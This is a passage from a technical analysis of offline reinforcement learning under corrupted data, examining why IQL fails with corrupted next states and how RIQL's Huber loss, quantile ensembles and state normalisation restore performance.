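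IQL scores 1.3 on Hopper, while behaviour cloning scores 19.5. This gap suggests that wrong values did more than make IQL's imitation weights meaningless, since that alone should have left the policy near behaviour cloning. The weights are exponential, so large value errors can concentrate the imitation on a few records that have nothing in common except those errors.

He and colleagues trained IQL again with the released code, for 2 million steps instead of 3 million. Their mean scores are 67.0 with corrupted actions, 58.1 with corrupted rewards, 35.3 with corrupted states and 17.6 with corrupted next states, in the same order as the original means and close to them. Individual results changed more. With corrupted states, Walker2d fell from 27.2 to 8.7 and Hopper rose from 52.0 to 75.8. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data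 Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains a third set of scores, but its figures for IQL, CQL and EDAC under single corruptions match the original ones exactly, so they do not count as a replication.

IQL holds up better than CQL and EDAC in most columns. To find out why, Yang and colleagues tested variants of IQL on Hopper and Walker2d, with 10 percent of each element corrupted. When they kept its value learning but trained the policy by gradient ascent on $Q$ instead of by imitating recorded actions, the score dropped to almost zero, well below behaviour cloning. Setting $\tau$ to 0.5, or removing expectile regression altogether, lowered the score much less. Imitation therefore limits how much bad values can harm the policy, although it did not limit the harm enough on Hopper with corrupted next states.

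### Where the ranking breaks down

On HalfCheetah, IQL scores lower with corrupted states (21.4) than with corrupted next states (36.7). Behaviour cloning already reaches 35.8 on this task, so IQL has little advantage over it to lose.

EDAC fails under random reward corruption on two of the three robots, scoring 4.3 on Walker2d and 2.6 on Hopper. With corrupted next states, it scores −0.1 and 0.8. Both kinds of corruption destroy the policy, so these near-zero scores don't show which would be worse at a lower level of corruption. On Walker2d, a corruption rate of 0.1 in the states, rewards or next states is enough to hurt EDAC badly.

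Other methods are vulnerable to different kinds of corruption. SQL, a close relative of IQL that also avoids unseen actions, averages 25.0 with corrupted next states but only 3.3 with corrupted states. Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions from the preceding states, actions and rewards, does not bootstrap. It stores no separate next states, so state and next-state corruption are the same for it, and it averages 51.1 under that corruption. Its worst result is 20.7, with corrupted actions. This different weakness fits the idea that bootstrapping transmits the damage in IQL, though the two methods differ in many other ways.

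The choice of data matters as much as the method. Yang and colleagues repeated the random corruptions on "medium-expert" datasets, which mix equal parts of expert and middling behaviour. They also tested AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. IQL's mean scores were:

| Data | Actions | Rewards | States | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
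| Medium-replay, three robots | 63.3 | 59.1 | 33.5 | 18.6 |
| Medium-expert, three robots | 93.0 | 94.2 | 55.1 | 83.5 |
| AntMaze, four datasets | 49.0 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 18.1 |

On medium-expert data, the gap between corrupting rewards and corrupting next states shrinks from 40 points to 11. Hopper's score alone rises from 1.3 to 69.7 at the same corruption rate and scale. The scores fit two possible explanations. Bad weights may do less harm because most of the recorded actions are now worth imitating (behaviour cloning averages 70.1 on these data). $V$ may also behave better at corrupted next states when the data come from two competent policies instead of a long learning history.

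On AntMaze, reward corruption lowers IQL's score more than next-state corruption does. The difference comes from the two medium mazes, where IQL averages 10.4 with corrupted rewards and 34.1 with corrupted next states. On the large mazes, both averages are below 3. But the noise scales also differed. Yang and colleagues lowered the corruption rate to 0.2 and the scale for states and next states to 0.3, because methods were more sensitive to such noise in the mazes, and set the reward scale to 30. Even if that means the usual range of −30 to 30, the noise can be up to thirty times the reward for reaching the goal.

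Which type of corruption does more damage can also vary within one method. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, tested MSG, another ensemble method, with ten seeds and reported raw returns. On HalfCheetah, the return was 4,340 under random reward corruption and only 213 under random next-state corruption. On Hopper the two were almost equal (1,600 and 1,553), and on Walker2d reward corruption was far worse (539 against 2,123). In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, however, next-state corruption was worse for MSG on Walker2d, with a normalised score of 7.4 against 18.4 for reward corruption.

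### Noise without a common scale

The experimenters drew corrupted rewards from between −30 and 30 and moved states by up to one standard deviation per coordinate. These changes have no common unit, so which is worse depends on the sizes the experimenters picked.

Only state and next-state corruption can be compared fairly. Both use the same noise formula, and their standard deviations are nearly equal because almost every next state is also the state of another record. IQL scores lower with corrupted next states than with corrupted states on medium-replay data (18.6 against 33.5), but lower with corrupted states on medium-expert data (55.1 against 83.5) and on AntMaze (4.8 against 18.1). Wrong next states can thus ruin IQL on particular data, above all on Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay, where even seemingly drastic reward errors do not, but the evidence does not support a general rule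 that they do the most damage.

Reward corruption and next-state corruption are naturally compared by how much each shifts the target. Replacing a true reward of 3 with a random number between −30 and 30 shifts the target by 17.6 in root mean square. A wrong next state has the same effect if it changes the network's value $V$ by 17.8, which is 6 percent of a value of 300. If $V$ typically changes by more than that at a corrupted next state, then next-state corruption simply shifted the targets more than reward corruption did. Yang and colleagues plot the distribution of the targets but do not report the size of these shifts.

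When the reward noise on Walker2d and Hopper was doubled, to random rewards between −60 and 60, IQL's mean score over the two robots fell only from 67.5 to 59.1. Corrupting next states at the original scale lowered it to 9.5. So moderately increasing random reward noise does not make it as damaging as corrupting next states.

The adversarial reward corruption gives a different picture. It multiplies a share $c$ of the rewards by $-\epsilon$, which makes the expected recorded reward

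$$(1-c)\,r-c\,\epsilon\,r=(1-c-c\epsilon)\,r.$$

At $c=0.3$ the expected reward is $0.4r$ for $\epsilon=1$ and $0.1r$ for $\epsilon=2$. IQL's mean over Walker2d and Hopper falls from 65.4 to 23.8 when $\epsilon$ rises from 1 to 2, which leaves it not far above behaviour cloning at 17.8. Above $\epsilon=2.33$ the expected reward has the wrong sign, and a learner that averages its targets would rank the worst actions highest no matter how much data it had.

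For a reward of 3, the adversarial corruption at $\epsilon=2$ shifts an affected target by only 9, while the random corruption at the same $\epsilon$ shifts it by 34.8 in root mean square. The smaller errors did much more harm because they all shift the target in the direction opposite to the true reward, whereas random errors largely cancel. When next states are corrupted, the average error may likewise do more damage than the rare extreme ones if the network tends to undervalue or overvalue corrupted postures.

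In their theory, Ye and colleagues measure reward and next-state corruption in the same unit, the change it makes to a record's expected target, and add these changes up over all records to get a total $\zeta$. For a simplified class of environments where rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $d\zeta/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes. When a fixed share of the data is corrupted by a fixed amount, $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $n$, so collecting more data does not lower this bound.

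The bound for IQL is of order $\sqrt{\zeta/N}$, where $N$ is the number of records. If 30 percent of records are always corrupted, $\zeta/N$ is constant, so more data does not lower this bound either. Yang and colleagues call IQL robust on the assumption that $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$. Their proof also assumes that the learner has already found the optimal value function, so it covers only the damage done in the policy step. Heavy-tailed targets would do their damage earlier, while the learner is still estimating $Q$ and $V$.

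### The kurtosis measurements

To find out why corrupted next states are so hard to handle, Yang and colleagues trained IQL for 3 million steps on different versions of the data, then computed 2,048 targets $r+\gamma V(s')$ for each. On Hopper, reward corruption hardly changed the distribution of the targets, while next-state corruption gave it a heavy tail. On both Hopper and Walker2d, kurtosis was much higher with corrupted next states than with clean data or corrupted rewards. They plot the kurtosis values without giving numbers, and note that higher kurtosis generally went with lower returns.

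This is a correlation over two robots and three kinds of data, and most of it comes from the contrast between corrupted next states and everything else. Any other effect of next-state corruption on the targets would correlate with low returns in the same way. Including HalfCheetah would have helped, because next-state corruption reduces IQL's returns only slightly there, so the heavy-tail explanation predicts targets with a lighter tail, or at least smaller errors. The state corruption results also show that IQL can fail without heavy tails of this kind, since corrupting $s$ does not change $s'$, and so does not change the input to the target.

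The timing is also a problem because, after 3 million steps on Hopper with corrupted next states, the policy had already failed and $V$ had been learning from its own errors throughout. Such a network may return erratic values at unfamiliar states regardless of what first went wrong. The heavy tail could therefore be a symptom of the collapse, or both a cause and a symptom.

#### Pooling targets from different states

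A regression suffers from noise in the targets for one state-action pair. The 2,048 targets come from all over the dataset, and they differ mostly because some states are worth more than others. Suppose the clean targets have variance $B$ and kurtosis $\kappa_B$ across the dataset, and corruption adds independent errors with mean zero, variance $W$ and kurtosis $\kappa_W$. The pooled kurtosis is then

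$$\kappa=3+\frac{(\kappa_B-3)\,B^2+(\kappa_W-3)\,W^2}{(B+W)^2}.$$

If $W$ is much smaller than $B$, the errors barely affect the result unless their own kurtosis is extremely high. The following illustration uses normally distributed clean targets with a standard deviation of 60 and adds errors to 30 percent of them. Each state-action pair has a single clean target, as in a deterministic simulator with $V$ fixed.

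| Errors in the corrupted 30 percent | Root-mean-square error over all targets | Kurtosis at one pair | Pooled kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −30 and 30 | 9.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Uniform between −300 and 300 | 95 | 6 | 4.5 |
| As in the first row, but 1 in 100 is uniform between −3,000 and 3,000 | 95 | 588 | 303 |

The first row resembles reward corruption. The kurtosis is 6 at a single pair, but the heavy tail is not visible in the pooled kurtosis. So the finding that reward corruption leaves the target distribution almost unchanged means that its noise is small compared with the differences in value between states, not that the noise is light-tailed.

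Corruption can visibly reshape the pooled distribution of targets only if its errors are about as large as the spread of values across the dataset, or if some of them are extreme. Either would be bad for learning. The result for next states is therefore decent evidence that corrupting them causes large errors in the targets, but weaker evidence that the shape of the targets' distribution is what harms learning.

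#### Size, shape and rarity

Kurtosis does not depend on scale, so multiplying every error by a thousand leaves the kurtosis at a single pair unchanged while the damage to a least-squares fit grows a thousandfold. In the last two rows of the table, the errors have almost the same variance, but the pooled kurtosis is 4.5 in one and 303 in the other. The mean of $n$ independent targets has an expected squared error of $W/n$ when the errors average zero, so both rows do about the same expected damage to a simple average. Under a squared loss, the damage comes from the variance of the errors. When kurtosis is high, a robust loss could do much better than the average, because most of the variance comes from a few targets that such a loss can discount. In a neural network trained with Adam, the shape of the error distribution may matter in its own right, but nobody has shown this for corrupted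 next states.

Kurtosis also rises as corruption becomes rarer. If the errors have mean zero and the targets are otherwise identical, kurtosis is inversely proportional to the share of targets corrupted, so uniform noise that gives a kurtosis of 6 at a corruption rate of 30 percent gives 180 at 1 percent. Rarer corruption also does less harm. If the rate changes and the noise stays the same, higher kurtosis at a single state-action pair would therefore go with less harm, the reverse of the correlation Yang and colleagues reported. They varied the rate from 0 to 0.5 on Walker2d but report only returns for those runs.

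### Other explanations

Yang, Wang and colleagues describe all corruption as uncertainty about action values. Their method, TRACER, learns a distribution of possible returns for each record and measures its entropy, which rises as the distribution spreads out. To test this measure, they labelled the corrupted records but hid the labels from the learner. They compared the average entropy of 32 clean and 32 corrupted records in each of 500 batches. Corrupted records tended to have higher entropy, even when training did not use entropy. Unlike pooled kurtosis, this measure applies to individual records. But all four elements were corrupted at once, so the results do not isolate the effect of corrupted next states, and a wide distribution need not have heavy tails.

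IQL scored higher on Hopper when all four elements were corrupted at random (25.3) than when only the next states were (1.3). A possible reason is that corrupting the states $s$ adds noisy postures to the inputs on which IQL trains $V$. This noise has the same distribution as the noise in $s'$, so $V$ no longer has to extrapolate as far. However, the standard error of the 25.3 score is 15.3, and on Walker2d and HalfCheetah the combined corruption was worse than next-state corruption alone. An easy way to test the explanation would be to train $V$ with artificial noise added to $s$, keeping $s'$ corrupted and everything else clean.

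#### Sharp minima

Xu and Chen suggest that corrupted data create sharp minima in the loss of the value function, places where a small change in the network's parameters raises the loss steeply. Networks that settle in such places tend to generalise poorly. Their remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), takes each training step in two parts. It first moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest,

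$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\rVert_2},$$

and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours regions where the loss stays low all around.

With SAM on the value network, IQL's average score rose from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption. RIQL, the robust variant, gained less, rising from 34.0 to 39.5 under random corruption and from 38.2 to 40.1 under adversarial corruption, and its score fell in 4 of 12 settings. Each setting had only three seeds, and $\rho$ was chosen separately for each robot and method, so the small differences are weak evidence.

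Xu and Chen corrupted either the states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards, but not next states, so their results cannot explain why wrong next states ruin IQL on Hopper. The link from corruption to sharpness is also unproven. Their figures compare IQL with and without SAM on the same corrupted HalfCheetah data, but testing the link requires comparing clean and corrupted data. SAM might help just as much on clean data.

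On HalfCheetah with corrupted states, using SAM only for $V$ raised RIQL's average score over four values of $\rho$ from 26.0 to 29.0, while using it only for $Q$ or only for the policy lowered the score to about 23. This result connects with the heavy-tail explanation because $V$ supplies the targets. If SAM also makes $V$ change less abruptly between neighbouring states, it might shrink the errors at corrupted next states. However, flatness in the parameters does not guarantee smoothness in the inputs, so this effect would need to be measured.

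#### Heavy-tailed policies

He and colleagues found heavy-tailed policies, which are another possible link between corruption and low scores. On Hopper medium-replay data, they drew 5,000 samples after 2 million training steps and computed the policy's excess kurtosis. For IQL on clean data it was about 0.3, close to that of a normal distribution. Every type of corruption raised it, especially reward corruption. RIQL's policies had even heavier tails than IQL's.

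The heavy tail of the policy does not explain the offline scores. Reward corruption gives the policy a pronounced tail, yet in the same set of runs IQL scored 55.2 on Hopper with corrupted rewards and 0.8 with corrupted next states. RIQL's policies have heavier tails than IQL's, but its average score over all twelve settings is higher, at 58.4 against 44.5.

Online training is another matter. When He and colleagues continued to train RIQL online, with half of the new transitions corrupted as well, its average score fell from 58.4 to 54.9. Their alternative, RPEX, keeps the offline policy fixed, trains a second one beside it, and lets each propose an action. It picks proposal $a_i$ from policy $\pi_i$ with a probability proportional to

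$$\exp\!\big(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha\big)+\kappa\,w_i,\qquad w_i=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a_i)-V(s)}{\pi_i(a_i\mid s)},\,-10000,\,100\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are constants (this $\kappa$ is not kurtosis). An action with a negative advantage and a low probability, which is typical of a heavy tail, gets a large penalty. RPEX raised the average to 75.2, compared with 66.6 for the same two-policy scheme without $w_i$.

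The gain depends on the type of corruption. With corrupted rewards, adding $w_i$ improved the mean over the three robots by 8.5 points, from 83.0 to 91.6. With corrupted next states, it improved the mean by only 2.2 points, from 61.7 to 63.9. He and colleagues attribute the small gain to errors in the bootstrapped targets, which better exploration does not fix. So even where heavy-tailed policies clearly do harm, the damage from corrupted next states seems to come mainly from errors in the learned values.

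### Separating cause from correlation

Changing the learner gives better evidence than comparing datasets. Under next-state corruption, IQL recovers much of its score when a Huber loss replaces the squared loss, as the heavy-tail explanation predicts. But a Huber loss also limits the effect of large errors that all have the same sign, and it can slow runaway growth. Using a single Q-function instead of the minimum of two also helps, which suggests that part of the damage is a steady downward drift in the values.

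Three candidate causes remain: extreme errors, an average error that does not cancel, and feedback from the learner's own values. A yoked experiment, in which one learner receives the errors that another one produces, could tell them apart. Train agent A with IQL on data with corrupted next states. The experimenter knows the true next states and can record, for each corrupted record and at every step, the shift

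$$\Delta_i=\gamma\,[V_A(\hat s'_i)-V_A(s'_i)].$$

Agent B trains on the same batches with the true next states, but the experimenter adds A's $\Delta_i$ to B's targets. B's targets then contain the same errors as A's, but these errors don't depend on B's own values. If A fails and B does well, the collapse requires feedback between an agent's values and the errors in its targets.

If B fails too, two further agents can show why. Agent C is trained with each $\Delta_i$ replaced by the current mean of the shifts plus or minus their standard deviation, with a random sign that stays fixed for each record. This removes the extremes but preserves the mean and variance of the errors over the corrupted records. If C does well, the heavy tail caused B's failure. Agent D is trained with the extremes left in place and the mean subtracted from every shift. If D does well, the average error caused the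 failure. Because C also breaks the link between a state and the size of its error, a further control is needed that shuffles the original $\Delta_i$ among the corrupted records.

None of the papers discussed here reports such an experiment. An easier check would be to measure the mean, variance and kurtosis of $\Delta_i$ in existing set-ups at several points in training, before and after the return collapses, on HalfCheetah and on both Hopper datasets. Hopper is the most informative test, because IQL scores 1.3 on one dataset and 69.7 on the other at the same corruption rate and scale. If the tails are equally heavy and the errors equally large on both, something other than the targets must account for the difference.

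## Robust regression losses

Under a squared loss, the pull of a target grows with its distance from the estimate, so one wrong record can move the fit by any amount. Robust losses put a limit on that pull. To train $Q$ in RIQL, Yang and colleagues chose the Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. For a TD error $x=r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)$ and a threshold $\delta$, they write the loss as below, with its derivative on the right:

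$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x^2}{2\delta} & |x|\le\delta\\[2mm] |x|-\dfrac{\delta}{2} & |x|>\delta\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \ell_\delta'(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x}{\delta} & |x|\le\delta\\[2mm] \mathrm{sign}(x) & |x|>\delta\end{cases}$$

The two pieces meet at $|x|=\delta$ with the same height and the same slope. Below the threshold, the loss is an ordinary squared loss with a different scale. Above it, the pull stays at 1 however large the error becomes:

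| TD error | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Huber, δ = 1 | Huber, δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The absolute loss $|x|$ also limits the influence of outliers, but its gradient does not shrink with the error, so with a fixed step size the estimate keeps jumping back and forth across the minimum. The Huber loss avoids this, and $\delta$ sets the balance between the robustness of the absolute loss and the smoother convergence of the squared loss.

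Many other papers multiply the formula by $\delta$, which makes the loss $x^2/2$ near zero and caps the gradient's magnitude at $\delta$ instead of 1. Both versions have the same best fit, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels constant factors in a loss, so the choice of scaling matters little in training. Both versions behave like a squared loss when $\delta$ is very large and like an absolute loss when it is very small.

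### Ten targets under a Huber loss

In the earlier example, nine targets were 100 and one was far too low. If the low target is more than $\delta$ below the fit $q$, it pulls downwards with a force of 1, and each clean target pulls upwards with a force of $(100-q)/\delta$. The forces balance when

$$9\cdot\frac{100-q}{\delta}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=100-\frac{\delta}{9}.$$

At $\delta=1$ this is 99.89, and the size of the outlier has dropped out of the answer.

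| Corrupted target | Squared loss | Huber, δ = 1 | Huber, δ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 96.9 | 99.89 | 96.9 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 99.89 | 96.7 |
| −98 | 80.2 | 99.89 | 96.7 |
| −989 | −8.9 | 99.89 | 96.7 |

With $\delta=30$, the mildest outlier falls within the quadratic part of the loss, so the fit is the same as under squared loss. A large threshold therefore protects only against extreme targets.

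If a share $c$ of the targets is wrong and all of them err in the same direction, the same calculation gives a shift of

$$\delta\,\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

At $c=0.3$ and $\delta=1$, the fit is 99.57, whereas least squares would give −227 with three targets at −989. The formula holds only while most targets are clean. If more than 50 percent are corrupted, the fit moves to the corrupted targets.

Errors with mixed signs do even less harm. Suppose three of the ten targets receive independent uniform noise between −30 and 30, roughly as in random reward corruption. The least-squares fit has a root-mean-square error of 3.0. Under a Huber loss with $\delta=1$, each wrong target contributes a pull of about +1 or −1, and the root-mean-square error is 0.25. If the noise is ten times larger, the least-squares error rises to 30, but the Huber error stays at about 0.25.

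These numbers assume that the clean targets are all equal. If they vary widely compared with $\delta$, the Huber fit is close to their median, which differs from the mean when outcomes are skewed.

### A small bias at every step

A shift of 0.43 looks negligible next to a value of 100, but bootstrapping adds it up. In the one-number model of feedback, all states had the same value $v$, a share $p$ of next states were corrupted, and the network returned $m$ times the proper value for them. With a Huber loss, each round of updates replaces $v$ with

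$$r+\gamma v\pm\delta\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where the sign is positive if the network overvalues the corrupted states and negative if it undervalues them. The formula applies once the corrupted targets are more than $\delta$ from the fit. Since $m$ no longer multiplies anything, the estimates always settle. With $r=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $p=0.3$ and $\delta=1$:

| $m$ | Long-run value, squared loss | Long-run value, Huber loss |
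|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 57 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.02 | 246 | 143 |
| 1.03 | 917 | 143 |
| 1.05 | No limit | 143 |

The Huber loss prevents runaway growth but still leaves an error of 43 percent. The error depends on how $\delta$ compares with the reward, and a threshold of $\delta=1$ is small compared with the values but not with the rewards. If the reward were 3 per step and the correct value 300, the same threshold would cause an error of 14 percent, and $\delta=0.1$ would reduce it to 1.4 percent.

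The targets in this model have no heavy tail, so the success of the Huber loss on real data does not prove that heavy tails were the problem.

### One record per state-action pair

The ten-target example relies on nine correct records with the same state-action pair as the wrong one. In a continuous state space, an exact pair $(s,a)$ usually occurs only once. For a single record, squared, absolute and Huber losses all have their minimum where $Q(s,a)$ equals the target, however wrong the target is. If a network could fit every record separately, replacing the squared loss would not change the final fit.

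Robustness must therefore come from generalisation. The gradient of the loss for one record is

$$-\,\ell_\delta'\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a).$$

If neighbouring records have similar gradients $\nabla_\theta Q_\theta$, a step that brings $Q$ closer to one corrupted target moves it away from several clean ones. The combined pull of the clean targets then outweighs that of the corrupted one, as in the example. A network that can bend sharply around a single point could still fit the corrupted target without moving away from the clean ones.

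Two features of the benchmark make memorising harder. The Q-network for Hopper has about 70,000 parameters, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of records it would have to fit separately. The target of a corrupted record also changes during training, because it depends on $V(\hat s')$.

The Huber loss also changes the order in which a network learns. In a batch with 77 corrupted and 179 clean records, suppose that each clean record has an error of 1 and one corrupted record has an error of 1,000. Under squared loss, the corrupted record's gradient with respect to the prediction is more than five times as large as those of all the clean records combined, so the network fits the outlier first. The Huber loss with $\delta=1$ caps the corrupted record's gradient at the size of a clean record's, so the network first learns the pattern that most records share. A network that would eventually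 memorise the wrong targets may therefore still spend much of its training close to the right values.

An experimenter who knows which records are corrupted can check whether the network has memorised them by looking at their TD errors at the end of training. The network has memorised the records if these errors have shrunk to the level of those on clean records, and has not fitted them if the errors are still large.

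The loss limits only the factor $\ell_\delta'$, while $\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$ can still be very large at an unusual input. Limiting the target's effect therefore does little to correct for a corrupted state or action, which pairs a plausible target with an unusual input.

### Lemma 5 and its assumptions

Yang and colleagues support the Huber loss with a theoretical result, Lemma 5. It fixes the value network $V_\psi$ and assumes that each target in the dataset is the correct one, $\bar Q(s,a)$, plus noise:

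$$r+\gamma V_\psi(s')=\bar Q(s,a)+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid s,a,s']=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\varepsilon|^{1+\nu}<\infty$$

for some $\nu>0$. Here $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the true reward plus the discounted average of $V_\psi$ over the next states that the real environment produces. The noise may have an infinite variance, as long as a slightly lower moment is finite. The lemma then states that Huber regression on $N$ records, with a suitable threshold, gives an estimate $\hat Q$ whose largest error over all state-action pairs is at most of order

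$$N^{-\min\{\nu/(1+\nu),\,1/2\}}.$$

| Finite moment | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Second or higher ($\nu\ge1$) | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 1.5th ($\nu=0.5$) | $N^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much |
| 1.1th ($\nu=0.1$) | $N^{-1/11}$ | 2,048 times as much |

The proof treats $Q$ as a table with one free entry for each state-action pair and applies a theorem on Huber regression by Sun, Zhou and Fan (2020). Each assumption limits what the result implies about corrupted next states.

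Taken literally, the zero-mean noise condition $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid s,a,s']=0$ implies that there is no noise. The reward is deterministic in this analysis and $V_\psi$ is fixed, so $\varepsilon$ is not random once $s'$ is known, and a mean of zero implies $\varepsilon=0$. The intended condition is presumably $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid s,a]=0$. Even this requires corrupted next states to have the right value on average. Adversarial corruption violates it by design because the attacker searches for next states with low values, and random corruption violates it whenever the network tends to overvalue or undervalue unfamiliar postures.

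If the noise does average zero, squared loss also works, and the typical error of an ordinary average shrinks at exactly the rates in the table. The advantage of Huber regression is that its rare large errors are smaller. When only the variance is known to be finite, the error that an average exceeds with probability 1/1,000 can be around $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$ times the typical one, while for a well-tuned Huber estimate the factor is of order $\sqrt{\ln 1000}\approx2.6$. This helps when learning a Q-function, which has to be accurate for many state-action pairs at once.

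For a fixed $V_\psi$, the benchmark's value targets have finite variance, because the noise in $s'$ is bounded and a fixed network returns bounded outputs on bounded inputs. All higher moments are finite too, so the convergence rate is $N^{-1/2}$ with either loss.

In a table of values, the entry for each state-action pair depends only on the records of that pair. If each pair occurs once, its Huber estimate is the single recorded target, and adding records of other pairs does not improve it. The $N$ in the bound is therefore useful only if the number of records per pair grows with it. The proof does not include the generalisation between neighbouring pairs that makes the loss work in practice.

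The lemma assumes a fixed value network $V$. In training, $V$ learns from $Q$, and the noise depends on $V$, so the lemma covers only one regression in a long series and does not establish whether the series converges.

The theorem of Sun, Zhou and Fan requires the threshold $\delta$ to grow with the sample size $N$, in proportion to $\sqrt N$ when the variance is finite. This growth makes the bias from asymmetric noise disappear in the limit. Yang and colleagues use fixed thresholds, so the limit in the lemma is correct only under extra conditions, such as symmetric noise.

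A model in which some records are wrong fits the problem better. *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution* (2022) takes this approach for linear models. It sets the threshold from the noise scale, high enough to leave the gradients of uncorrupted samples unchanged while still bounding those of corrupted samples. Choosing such a threshold is harder for a Q-function because ordinary TD errors change in size during training.

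### RIQL with wrong next states

RIQL makes three changes to IQL. It uses the Huber loss for $Q$, replaces the minimum of two Q-functions with a quantile over several, and rescales each coordinate of the states to mean 0 and variance 1, computed over all recorded states and next states together. The loss for $V$ remains the squared expectile loss. The table gives the normalised scores of Yang and colleagues on medium-replay data with corrupted next states, at a rate of 0.3 and a scale of 1:

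| Robot | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36.7 | 43.1 | 26.7 | 35.8 |
| Walker2d | 17.7 | 78.2 | −0.1 | 60.6 |
| Hopper | 1.3 | 51.5 | 1.3 | 65.7 |
| Mean | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

RIQL scores more than twice as high as behaviour cloning (23.8), so the learned values are useful again. On HalfCheetah under adversarial corruption, however, RIQL only matches behaviour cloning. The adversarial scores on Walker2d and Hopper have standard deviations of about 21 over four seeds, so Hopper's higher score under the adversarial attack than under random noise may be due to chance.

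RIQL improves on IQL far more when next states are corrupted than when other parts of the transition are. Under random corruption, the gain is 39 points for next states, 11 for rewards, 9 for actions and 6 for states. With corrupted next states, RIQL also outscores IQL on other data, by 96.5 to 83.5 on the medium-expert datasets and 36.6 to 18.1 on AntMaze.

If the loss limits the influence of each wrong target, larger errors should do little extra harm. When Yang and colleagues doubled the random noise in the next states, RIQL's score hardly changed on Walker2d (77.8) and fell slightly on Hopper (45.8). Doubling the scale of the adversarial attack left the Walker2d score at 66.0 but cut the Hopper score from 65.7 to 29.9. A stronger attack can give more of the errors the same sign, and the Huber loss does not remove the resulting bias.

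A similar check is possible for adversarial reward corruption. At a scale of 2, the corruption shrinks the average recorded reward to a tenth of its clean value, so squared loss estimates a reward of 3 as 0.3. If the clean targets agree, a Huber loss with $\delta=1$ would estimate it as 2.57. On Walker2d, IQL scores 22.9 and RIQL 81.1, which is consistent with the calculation. On Hopper, IQL scores 24.7 and RIQL 35.5, and the calculation does not explain why this gain is so much smaller.

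RIQL also benefited from tuning. Yang and colleagues searched over four values of $\delta$, three quantiles and two ensemble sizes, and the settings they list differ between robots and types of corruption. They kept $\tau$ and $\beta$ fixed for both methods. Picking the best of 24 combinations by test score would inflate the result somewhat, and someone with a corrupted dataset but no simulator could not do it. The inflation is unlikely to explain gains of 50 or 60 points on Hopper and Walker2d, but it could explain much of the smaller gains with corrupted states.

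#### What the Huber loss contributes

To separate the effects of the three changes, Yang and colleagues compared IQL with and without the Huber loss and removed one component at a time from RIQL. They plotted these results without giving exact scores.

Adding only the Huber loss to IQL improved its returns markedly under next-state corruption. When states, actions, rewards and next states were all corrupted at a rate of 0.2, removing the Huber loss from RIQL reduced performance more than removing either the quantile estimator or state normalisation. When only one element was corrupted at a time on Walker2d and Hopper, the Huber loss helped most with rewards and next states, while the quantile estimator helped most with states and actions. Normalising the states helped with all four.

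This pattern is expected because the Huber loss acts on the target, and only corrupted rewards and next states shift the target. Xu and Chen also note that even robust algorithms can fail when the states are corrupted.

Yang and colleagues' heavy-tail explanation accounts less well for the Huber loss's benefit under corrupted rewards. In their measurements, reward corruption barely changed the overall distribution of the targets, yet the Huber loss still helped. A plausible reason is that it limits the influence of errors that are large compared with the variation among similar records, which a pooled distribution can hide. If so, the ablation supports the broader claim that large errors in a minority of targets harm training with a squared loss, whether or not the pooled targets have a heavy tail.

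The gains also show that the networks do not memorise all the corrupted targets within 3 million steps, because changing the loss could not help this much if they did.

### Which way δ runs

Under the printed formula, the loss becomes more like squared loss as $\delta$ grows, but the same paper's appendix describes the reverse. According to the appendix, the boundary between the two pieces moves far from the origin as $\delta$ approaches 0, so the loss resembles squared loss, and a larger $\delta$ makes it resemble absolute loss. In the experiment discussed there, with all four elements corrupted, $\delta=0.1$ performed most like IQL, $\delta=1$ was best or nearly best, and $\delta=3$ was slightly worse.

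Both descriptions cannot be right. The instructions that Yang and colleagues published with their code give the default corruption rate and scale but do not define $\delta$. The values they chose for each setting offer some evidence:

| Corrupted element | Random (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper) | Adversarial (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 1, 1 |
| Actions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
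| Rewards | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 0.1 |
| Next states | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Under random corruption, tuning gave small values of the Huber parameter for corrupted states and actions, where the Huber loss helps least, and large values for corrupted rewards and next states, where it helps most. This makes sense if small values bring the loss close to squared loss, as in the appendix. Under the printed formula, large values do that instead, so tuning would have given the loss closest to squared loss where robustness matters most.

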